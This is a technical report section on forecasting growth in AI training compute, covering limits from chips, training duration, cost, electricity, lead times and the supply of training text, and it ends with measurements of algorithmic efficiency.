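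The best weights depend on how the growth rate changes, according to work by Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich reported in *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024). If the rate changes often and by small amounts, the best weights are close to those of exponential smoothing. If it changes rarely and by a lot, the best weights are constant between breaks and step up or down at each break. The upheaval of 2010 was closer to a rare, large change, so smoothly fading weights were probably not ideal there. But step weights require knowing when the break happened, and the review concludes that no fully satisfactory procedure for choosing windows or weights seems to exist. Short windows are risky too, as in the financial crisis, when they left out earlier periods of turbulence.

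Choosing the window from the data can still improve forecasts in longer series. In simulations of economic forecasting, *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) found that it cut the error by at least 28% relative to using the full sample when the underlying relationship changed, and did about as well as the full sample when it didn't. The compute record has only five yearly gains since 2020, which is very little data for choosing a window.

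None of these methods can predict when the growth rate will change. Two histories that match up to December 2017 produce the same smoothed forecast, even if growth slows in January 2018 in only one of them. Smoothing and window selection only determine how quickly the forecast adapts after the change. A damped trend forecasts a slowdown every year, including years when growth is about to speed up.

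Forecasters need information beyond past compute totals to anticipate a particular break. For example, Epoch AI calculates that longer training runs account for about a third of compute growth since 2018, and that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

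## Foreseeing a slowdown from chips, training time and money

The hardware formula for training compute multiplies training time by the number of chips, their speed and their utilisation, and forecasters can extrapolate each of these four factors separately. If every factor keeps growing at a constant past rate, training compute also grows at a constant rate, and the forecast is again a single straight line on a log scale. Separate extrapolation therefore adds information only when there is a reason to think that one factor can't keep growing as it has. Utilisation is the simplest example. It can't exceed 100%, so a developer that starts at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5 in total.

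### Where the growth has come from

Epoch AI fitted a log-linear trend to each of the other three factors for frontier models since 2018. The ranges below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of 500 bootstrap samples.

| Quantity | Growth factor per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 |
| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 |
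| Product, for models with all three figures | 4.27 | 3.58 to 4.93 |
| Training compute | 4.17 | 3.74 to 4.62 |

The number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, training time for a third and chip speed for the rest. Multiplying the three annual growth factors gives only 3.6, compared with 4.17 for total compute, because many models lack at least one of the figures, so each trend comes from a different set of models. Over five years the gap compounds to a factor of two, so splitting up a trend can add errors as well as information.

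Only 22 of the models had an estimate of utilisation, which grew by about 1.1 times a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2). Epoch AI left utilisation out of the main results because the sample was small and the trend slight.

### How long a run is worth continuing

Training time has the most specific limit. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model on a given date. Starting earlier allows more training, but it commits the developer to the chips and methods available at the start. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that chips do 1.35 times as much computation per dollar. A year's wait therefore makes the same budget about 4.05 times as productive. In a simple version of the argument, the effective compute of a run that lasts D years is proportional to

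D × 4.05^(−D)

This is highest at D = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate of the longest worthwhile run. Epoch's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of the uncertainty comes from algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved by a factor of only 2 a year, the formula would give 12 months, and if they improved by a factor of 6, it would give less than 6 months.

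The limit is soft, because the formula is nearly flat around its peak at 8.6 months. A run of 6 or 12 months reaches 94% of the maximum, while a run of two years reaches 46%. Developers could go past 8.6 months with little loss, or stop lengthening their runs sooner because the last few months add so little. The limit applies to useful training rather than the number of operations, so a developer could keep raising its training compute with longer runs, but would probably get a worse model than if it had waited for better methods. If only hardware progress counted, the best length would be more than three years.

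Epoch AI estimated from 38 frontier language models released since 2020 that training time has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5). At that rate, runs would reach the limit in May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029). The central estimates imply that a typical frontier run would last about seven months in September 2026. Even the generous figure of 175 days used earlier for GPT-6 Astra is slightly under six months, so there is little sign yet that the limit has stopped growth.

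If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5 times a year to 3.6, or from 4.8 to 3.4 using Epoch AI's estimate that allows for a jump around 2018. Either way, the loss is about 0.15 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, which adds up to a factor of three between May 2027 and the end of 2030.

Such a change would be very hard to see in the compute record. By the earlier formula for detection delays, confirming it from yearly gains would take 16 years if the standard deviation of those gains is 0.29 OOM and 47 years if it is 0.50 OOM. The duration argument gives a date in advance, and forecasters can check it directly against training times.

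Developers could also prevent the slowdown by using more chips. To keep compute growing at the same rate while training time stays flat, they would have to multiply the number of chips by about 2.4 each year instead of 1.7. Epoch AI suggests that they might build clusters faster or spread a training run over several clusters. Whether they can do so depends on the supply of chips.

### Chip supply and the share taken by one run

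Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold has already slowed to 2.5 times a year. In 2023, according to Epoch AI, the rate was about 6 times, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There is some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and might reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. In contrast to that slowing, the computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's hardware research overview, *AI chips*.

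Epoch AI estimates that the total computing capacity of installed chips has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. New sales add to this total, and recent purchases make up most of it. If sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, growth in total capacity will therefore slow towards that rate.

Training compute can outgrow the stock for a while, but only if the largest run takes a rising share of it or lasts longer. With utilisation constant,

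growth in the run's share = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in total capacity × growth in training time)

The table shows how fast the share has to grow for training compute to grow 5 times a year.

| Growth in total capacity | Training time grows 1.4 times a year | Training time constant |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times a year | 1.1 times a year | 1.5 times a year |
| 2.5 times a year | 1.4 times a year | 2.0 times a year |

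The first cell describes the period since 2022 reasonably well. Capacity and training time together grew almost as fast as training compute, so the largest run's share of capacity hardly had to rise. The last cell shows where the trends are heading. If chip sales keep growing 2.5 times a year and runs stop getting longer, that share has to double every year.

Training runs still have room to take a larger share of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW. At 15% of OpenAI's computing power, Astra used very roughly 1% of the world total. A share that doubles every year would go from 1% to 10% in a little over three years and to 100% in less than seven. No single run will use every AI chip in the world, so at these rates growth has to slow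 by the early 2030s. This crude calculation overstates Astra's share because OpenAI added capacity during 2026.

Individual companies can grow faster than total capacity for longer by taking capacity from others. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, or about fourfold a year. But customers used a growing share of it, and the share used for research and training fell between 2024 and 2025, to about half.

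Earlier growth drew on existing chip production that could be switched to AI, and this may also be running out. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a blog post, notes that before ChatGPT, chipmakers were already producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Factories could switch quickly to AI chips. Once AI takes most of the suitable production, further growth requires new factories, which take years to build.

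### The cost of staying on the trend

The annual growth factor of the largest run's cost equals that of training compute divided by that of computation per dollar. With compute growing 5 times a year and computation per dollar growing 1.35 times, cost rises 3.7 times a year.

Measured growth in training costs has been slower. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of 45 frontier models and found growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. They spread the price of the hardware over its useful life and charged each run only for the time it used. By this method GPT-4 cost $40 million, although buying its hardware cost about $800 million. Estimates for individual models trained on GPUs may be off by a factor of three to four, but using cloud rental prices instead gave a similar growth rate of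 2.6 times a year. Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated growth of 0.5 OOM, or 3.2 times, a year for 124 systems from 2009 to 2022.

Starting from the same estimate for GPT-4, the cost of the largest run would pass $1 billion in 2027 if it grew 2.4 times a year, and would be around $7.5 billion that year if it grew 3.7 times a year. Either amount is possible for the largest technology companies, so the trend has no obvious financial ceiling in the next year or two. Earlier trends were much steeper.

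OpenAI had found that compute was doubling about every 3.5 months, and in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated how long anyone could pay for that growth. Computation was getting ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. A company could spend perhaps $20 billion at most, the size of Amazon's or Google's yearly research budget, which would sustain the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could spend perhaps $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, which would sustain it for 5 to 6 years. If hardware costs fell a thousandfold beyond the normal trend, growth could continue for another 3 to 4 years. Carey concluded that the trend would end within 3.5 to 10 years. Epoch AI's 2022 projection of compute growth used the same argument.

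The trend ended for reasons other than cost. According to Lyzhov, GPT-3 may have cost between $5 million and $12 million in 2020, about as much as Carey's estimate for AlphaGo Zero and less than a thousandth of the company ceiling. Carey had said that his dates were upper bounds and that growth might stop sooner, for instance if AI research proved less economically useful. His calculation was sound, but a forecaster who used his earliest date as a prediction would have expected several more years of growth at the old rate.

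Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise in January 2022 with a doubling time of 3.4 months and Google's cloud prices. On that trend, the largest model would cost $3.5 billion by October 2022, as much as the US National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory, and more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. Even if computation per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass GDP by May 2027. They also calculated that by December 2025, training a single model would require all the AI chips in data centres for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years.

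Lohn and Musser were right about the old trend. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for its release date. But ruling out growth of nearly 12 times a year does little to establish whether the next rate will be 2 or 5. They thought scaling would probably slow rather than stop, and estimated that a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and cost about $200 million. The following year, OpenAI released GPT-4, which used about half that compute.

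Their engineering argument held up less well. They considered moving data between chips the main obstacle to larger models, when Megatron-Turing NLG used 4,480 GPUs. Three years later, xAI trained Grok 3 on a cluster of more than 100,000. Demand was also hard to foresee. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, a summary of Lohn's 2023 report, suggested that demand for the largest models was slowing, but in 2023 quarterly additions of AI computing capacity were growing about sixfold a year.

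A newer financial limit is the cash flow of the companies that build data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, spending can grow faster than their business only if they draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. Investors can stop that growth at any time, and no formula predicts when they might.

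### Electricity and the view to 2030

In 2024, a post on a discussion forum gave a 33% chance that growth in the number of GPUs used for the leading training runs would slow significantly right after GPT-5. The author expected GPT-5 to need about 250 megawatts, more than the largest data centre at the time seemed to use. Another tenfold increase would require a site of 1 to 2.5 gigawatts, which didn't exist and would take years to build. Commenters replied that developers could train across several sites, and the author accepted that the claim was probably wrong.

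GPT-5 was smaller than the author assumed, so the forecast was never properly tested. But the obstacle it relied on soon shrank. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had found a slower doubling time of nine months for leading systems. Epoch AI reports that the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle has about 1.1 GW of power capacity and cost $35 billion.

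The most detailed study of physical limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* (2024). It asks whether training compute could keep growing 4 times a year until the end of the decade, which would lead to a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Besides training data, the subject of the next section, it covers these limits:

| Constraint in 2030 | Supply for one run | Largest feasible run (FLOP) |
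|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays in processing data in sequence | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power is likely to be the first constraint on growth in training compute. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger than the one for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose 16,000 chips needed 27 MW. Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW.

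Epoch AI projected that US data centres would have about 30 GW of power available for AI by 2030. It assumed that the best-supplied company would control a third of this and could put 80% of its share, or about 8 GW, into one training run.

The first part of that estimate already looks too low, and the second too high. If all AI chips sold as of 2025 need 30 GW, and 72% of AI computing power is in the United States, as Epoch AI estimates from customs records, then US chips already need more than 20 GW. That is over two-thirds of the projection for 2030, although some of these chips may not be running yet. Epoch AI has also since estimated that training, experiments and serving users each take about a third of AI power. With a third instead of 80%, the projected 30 GW would leave 3.3 GW for the largest run, and with Astra's 15% it would leave 1.5 GW. The study's conclusion may still be right,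 but only if the total supply is much larger or a company gives far more of its capacity to one model.

Training compute has so far grown about as fast as the study projected. Grok 4 used almost exactly as much as growth of 4 times a year from GPT-4 would give. From Grok 4, reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 requires growth of only 3.0 times a year, so that could happen even if training time stops growing in 2027.

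Later work is also optimistic that growth can continue. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes continued exponential growth until 2030 as likely, and lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an Epoch AI extrapolation in which the leading system of June 2030 has 2 million chips, costs $200 billion and needs 9 GW. The researchers expected companies to find the chips and the money more easily than the power.

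### Lead times and company plans

Even companies with enough money have to wait for data centres and chip factories to be built. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a model and deploying it. Renting a few thousand GPUs takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A very large data centre takes 2 to 3 years, and a new chip factory takes 4 to 5. Investors want to see returns at one scale before they pay for the next, so longer waits at one scale delay the ones after it. If the mid-2025 trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

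The predicted slowdown applies to a company's total compute. Epoch AI thought that training compute could still grow 5 times a year for another one or two years if companies gave training a larger share of that total. It also noted that xAI had built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, instead of the usual one to two years. The slowdown hasn't appeared in OpenAI's budget so far. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 2.2 times in the year to mid-2025, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

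Company plans can extend such figures several years ahead. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press, into FLOP by assuming that computation per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. On this assumption, compute for research and training grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. In the paper's model, where AI capabilities grow in proportion to compute, the slowdown means that AI systems able to do month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

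A company's plan includes information that a fitted trend line lacks, such as contracts for data centres that don't exist yet. But the company revises its plan as it raises money and gains customers, and its plans for the most distant years are the least firm. A slowdown in the last two years of a forecast may therefore partly reflect how far ahead the company had arranged its purchases. OpenAI's newer $50 billion commitment covers only 2026, so it doesn't show whether growth will slow after 2028. The forecast also covers all of OpenAI's research compute, and the largest single training run could grow faster or slower than that total.

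*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, forecasts a sharper slowdown at a similar date. After 2027 to 2029, training compute would grow 3 to 4 times more slowly, so scaling that took about six years would take 20 to 25. If compute now grows fivefold a year, that would mean growth of only 1.5 to 1.7 times a year.

### How precisely a limit can be dated

The date of a limit depends on how much room is left and how fast it shrinks:

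years until the limit = log(limit ÷ current need) ÷ log(growth in need ÷ growth in the limit)

When demand for training compute grows much faster than the limit on it, errors in estimating that limit barely change the forecast date of a slowdown. Lohn and Musser calculated that even ten times as many chips would postpone their chip limit by only a year. The two growth rates are now much closer. If training compute grows 5 times a year and chip capacity 2.5 times, the same tenfold error moves the date by 3.3 years. If the length of training runs also keeps growing 1.4 times a year, the error moves the date by 6.5 years. Current estimates of chip and power limits easily differ by a factor of ten, so a slowdown date based on them is only a rough guide.

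The formula also takes growth in the limit as given, but companies work to raise it. They built gigawatt sites within about two years of the forum forecast and connected far more chips than Lohn and Musser thought practical. Forecasters who treat a limit as fixed will therefore tend to predict slowdowns too early. Those who ignore limits make the opposite error, as anyone extending the 2018 trend to 2026 would have. A more useful forecast gives the probability that a limit will bind by a certain date and the growth rate if it does. For training time, it could give the probability that runs stop getting longer in 2027, and predict compute growth of 3.6 times a year if they do and growth in chip numbers doesn't speed up to compensate.

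## Extrapolating the growth of training data

The previous section covered every limit in Epoch AI's 2030 study except data. Money does less to relieve a shortage of text than a shortage of chips. Paying 10 million people to write all day for a year would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and produce about 70 trillion words, and developers already train on tens of trillions. Forecasters have extrapolated dataset sizes in much the same way as compute, and they published dates when they expected the trend to break, some of which have passed.

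### Tokens, repeats and compute

Dataset size is the number of different examples in the training data. Our World in Data (2026), which charts Epoch AI's figures, explains that a model trained several times on the same 100 photos still has a dataset size of 100. For language models the unit is usually the token, which is about 0.8 of an English word. Training compute includes every pass through the data, called an epoch. The original Transformer processed 7.5 billion tokens, but Epoch AI lists its dataset at 1.9 billion, which implies about four epochs.

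The amount of data a developer needs depends on its compute. The usual guide is the Chinchilla scaling law, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains that E is the loss from the part of language that no model can predict. The second term is the extra loss from using a model that is too small, and the third is the extra loss from training on too little data.

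Compute is about 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget more tokens mean fewer parameters. The best number of tokens grows in proportion to C^(α ÷ (α + β)), which is the square root of compute if the two exponents are equal. In practice they are close, and the best ratio for a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) is around 20 tokens per parameter. Putting N = D ÷ 20 into the compute formula gives

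D = √(20 × C ÷ 6)

If compute grows 5 times a year, compute-optimal datasets grow only 2.2 times a year. The compute-optimal dataset for a run the size of Grok 4 would be about 41 trillion tokens if all its compute went to pretraining a dense model.

### How fast datasets have grown

Epoch AI estimates that language-model datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year. Its earlier estimates were much lower. *Trends in training dataset sizes* gave 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 1.6. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) found a doubling time of 15.8 months, or a factor of 1.7 a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.1. The paper's 2024 revision used 2.4. Both 2.4 and 3.7 are above the 2022 interval, and after five years, growth at 3.7 rather than 1.7 would make a dataset about 50 times larger.

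Part of the increase probably comes from a change in the sample. Epoch AI's list includes many 2018 models trained on 2 million tokens, whereas every language model on it since the start of 2024 was trained on at least 1.5 trillion. When the tiny datasets drop out, the fitted line gets steeper even if the largest datasets grow no faster. The largest dataset grew from 1.0 trillion tokens for Google's mT5-XXL in October 2020 to 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025, or 2.2 times a year.

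That happens to match the square-root rule, but compute explains little of the growth. The last column below applies the rule to each model's compute. The rule is only a rough guide for Llama 4 Behemoth, Qwen3 and GLM-5, which are mixture-of-experts models.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Dataset (trillion tokens) | Compute-optimal dataset (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.37 | 1.0 |
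| Llama 3-70B | Apr 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 15 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Apr 2025 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 30 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B | Apr 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 36 | 4.0 |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | 28.5 | 4.8 |

From GPT-3 to Qwen3, training compute grew 15-fold and the dataset grew 97-fold. Developers went from using too little data for their compute to using several times the optimal amount. Using more than the optimal amount is called overtraining, and developers do it because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. A forecaster who extends the dataset trend therefore also assumes that overtraining will keep increasing.

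GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has the largest dataset found in a search of 2026 disclosures. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* and *GLM-5 Scales Up* both report 28.5 trillion tokens, up from 23 trillion for GLM-4.5 six months earlier. The compute in the table is calculated from GLM-5's 40 billion active parameters. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only 23 trillion for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, released on the same day. The table omits the larger number because it looks like an estimate calculated from compute.

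Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens. It warns that recent data is incomplete because several of the most compute-intensive models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no published dataset size. The report draws on Epoch AI's database, so it doesn't independently confirm Epoch's figures. Qwen3 used about 1% of Grok 4's compute, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the largest runs use more text than Qwen3 did.

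### Projecting demand and supply

Villalobos and colleagues forecast when one training run would use all the public text that people have written. They averaged two projections of demand, giving each equal weight. The first extends the past growth of datasets, and the second uses the square-root rule to convert a training compute forecast from 2022 into tokens. The second projection follows the first until about 2030, then falls below it because the compute forecast slows as spending reaches its limits. Because of the square root, a compute forecast that is ten times too high makes the projected dataset only about three times too large.

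*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho et al., 2024) estimates the stock of public human text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure excludes text too poor to train on and allows for using good text more than once. Projected demand for training data reaches the stock in 2028 in the median case, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. A compute-optimal run would by then take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times Grok 4's compute. Training compute growing 5 times a year from Grok 4 would also reach that level in 2028.

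Overtraining brings the date forward. If developers use 5 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, they need √5 times as much text for the same compute and reach the limit in 2027. At 100 times the optimal ratio, which might maximise profit under some assumptions about demand, Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use the full stock by 2025. The largest disclosed dataset of that year was about an eighth the size of the estimated stock.

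### The 2022 dates and what happened

The first version of the forecast was far more alarming. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, a November 2022 summary, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Their median date was mid-2024 based on past dataset growth and early 2024 based on compute. They expected low-quality text to last until 2032 or 2040.

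| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Usable text | About 10 trillion tokens | About 300 trillion tokens |
| Past growth of datasets | 1.7 times a year | 2.4 times a year |
| Median date of full use | 2024 | 2028 |
| Range | 2023 to 2025 | 2026 to 2032 |

Villalobos and colleagues based their 2022 estimate of the stock of high-quality text on existing books, scientific papers and public code. They assumed that these would make up 30–50% of a good dataset and scaled up to get the total. Later research showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than such curated collections, which raised the estimate by a factor of 5. Other research found that models could train on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which raised it by another factor of 2 to 5.

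Their projection of demand for training data was about right. Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so datasets passed the supposed limit of 10 trillion at about the predicted time. But the predicted slowdown didn't follow, because the estimate of how much text developers could use was too low. A year later the largest dataset was 36 trillion tokens, and the compute record rose tenfold during 2025.

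In *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, Quach (2024) reports that the leader of one study didn't expect AI companies to feel a shortage of new text until at least the end of the decade. As late as April 2024, headlines based on that study warned that companies could run out that year.

The first forecast was wrong because its stock estimate was thirty times too low. The revised estimate delayed the median date by only four years, which is about how long demand takes to grow thirtyfold at 2.4 times a year. For the same reason, the tenfold range in the 2024 stock estimate corresponds to just 2.6 years of growth.

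The 2024 window has only just begun. If datasets had grown 2.4 times a year since Qwen3, the largest would have reached about 70 trillion tokens by the time of GLM-5. The disclosed figures are well below that. Growth may have slowed, or the developers with the most data may no longer publish its size.

### A limit that past demand can't reveal

Suppose datasets grow by a factor g each year until they reach a stock of S tokens. The largest dataset after t years is

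D(t) = the smaller of D₀ × gᵗ and S

Until training datasets grow as large as the stock of available data (S), the stock doesn't affect their size, so past dataset sizes would look the same whether S were 100 trillion tokens or 1,000 trillion.

The series also provides little indication of how close the limit is. At growth of 2.4 times a year, the largest dataset uses 7% of the stock three years before reaching the limit, 17% two years before and 42% one year before. Once it reaches the limit, it can grow only as fast as people write new text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that growth at about 7% a year for all text in 2022, and 4–5% for high-quality text.

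A real shortage would probably be less abrupt. Text varies in quality, so developers can lower their standards gradually, and they would start repeating good text well before using everything. The 300 trillion tokens already include a factor of 2 to 5 for repetition. Without it, the stock is 60 trillion to 150 trillion. If a run of Grok 4's size needed 41 trillion tokens in July 2025 and the need grew 2.2 times a year, developers would run out of unused text between early 2026 and early 2027. Repeating text would delay the shortage until about the start of 2028.

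### What a repeated token is worth

The most direct measurements are recent. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs. They compared each with models of the same size trained once on fresh text. If U is the number of unique tokens, D the number processed and U′ the amount of fresh text that gives the same loss, the average value of a repeated token is

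η = (U′ − U) ÷ (D − U)

A value of 1 means that repeats are as good as new text. Repeats were worth 0.87 to 1.02 in a second epoch. Their average value fell to one half after four to five epochs at up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. If repeats are worth half as much as new text, using a text five times is equivalent to having three times as much new text, and using it ten times is equivalent to having 5.5 times as much. Villalobos and colleagues' allowance of 2 to 5 therefore looks about right. At growth of 2.4 times a year, this much repetition delays the shortage by one to two years.

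Further repetition eventually does harm. Lovelace and colleagues found that the damage grows faster than the number of repeats and is worse for large models with little data. Their simplest formula adds to the Chinchilla law a penalty proportional to repeats × parameters ÷ unique tokens. They tested this type of law by training the models it predicted would perform best. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the predicted optimum was 700 million parameters and 10 epochs under the original law, and 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs under their most detailed version. The second model had lower prediction error, with a perplexity of 17.7 compared with 20.4 for the first. A developer short of text can therefore still make good use of extra compute by training a larger model.

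These limits depend on the training recipe. Lovelace and colleagues cut the penalty by about 70% with much stronger weight decay, which keeps parameter values small. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repetition, stronger regularisation and groups of models to match a baseline while using 5.17 times less data. That experiment used 200 million tokens, and Qwen3's dataset is 180,000 times larger, so the result may not hold at that scale.

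Repeating data can work better after pretraining. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning for several epochs on a small set of worked reasoning examples could beat a single pass over a larger set using the same compute.

### Synthetic text and other substitutes

AI models can already produce enough text, but its value for training depends on how much a model learns from it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested how well models learn from synthetic text, using more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained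 on ordinary web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text, and training on synthetic textbooks alone gave clearly worse results.

Rewriting a small collection also seems to work better than repeating it. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) found that generated text gave 3.4 to 8.6 times as many effective tokens as repetition, in models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters. In one case, the effective token count exceeded the number of tokens the model had trained on.

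*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) rates repeated and synthetic tokens on one scale, where 0 means worthless and 1 means as good as fresh text. The case above is over 1, and about a quarter of Chai and Xiong's comparable runs were below 0 because repetition left the model worse than a single pass had, so a forecaster can't safely multiply the text supply by one fixed number. Stanford HAI concludes that there is still no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully replace human text in pretraining, though it works well in post-training. It also cites an analysis in which AI wrote over half of newly published online content from January 2025, so new web pages may add less human text than forecasts of the text stock assume.

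Other media and private text would help less than their volume suggests. Villalobos and colleagues counted each image or second of video as roughly 30 tokens and concluded that existing images and video could not prevent a shortage. Social media and private messages could raise the raw total to 3 quadrillion tokens, but that would delay the limit by only about a year and a half. Using private messages would also seriously violate people's privacy.

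Reinforcement learning weakens the link between compute and human text, because the model generates its own training material and the developer needs tasks with checkable answers. If half of a run's compute goes to reinforcement learning, applying the square-root rule to the other half gives 29% fewer pretraining tokens than applying it to the total. Better use of data, which the next section covers as part of algorithmic efficiency, further reduces the need for text.

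### Whether data has slowed compute

By late 2026, there was no clear sign that a shortage of text had slowed growth in training compute. When Epoch AI updated its dashboard in November, it still expected growth to continue through 2030. Stanford HAI found that compute kept rising while reported parameter counts stayed near 1 trillion for three years. Gaps in the 2026 compute estimates limit this evidence.

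A data shortage might not show up in the compute record, because developers could keep the dataset fixed and put all extra compute into more parameters. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that with 300 trillion tokens, the gains from doing so would level off at about what two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling would provide. Until the gains leveled off, compute could grow at the old rate, but each further increase would improve the models less.

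A shortage of training text may therefore show up in model performance before it shows up in compute. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Developers had reason to move towards reinforcement learning even without a shortage, since it was then the cheaper way to improve a model, but scarce text could also have pushed them towards it.

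## Extrapolating algorithmic efficiency

Better use of text is only one part of algorithmic efficiency, which many forecasts assume roughly triples each year, on top of growth in training compute.

Measuring algorithmic efficiency requires comparing two training runs that perform equally well. But developers usually use new methods to train larger models that score higher, rather than to repeat an old result, so analysts have to infer how much of the improvement came from the methods.

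### Matching an old score with less compute

The most direct approach is to fix a score and track the smallest amount of compute that reaches it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, AlexNet had the correct label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained newer designs from scratch until they matched that accuracy, and calculated

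compute = FLOP per image × images per pass through the data × number of passes

EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many FLOP per pass, so it needed 44 times less compute. Over those seven years, efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7 times a year.

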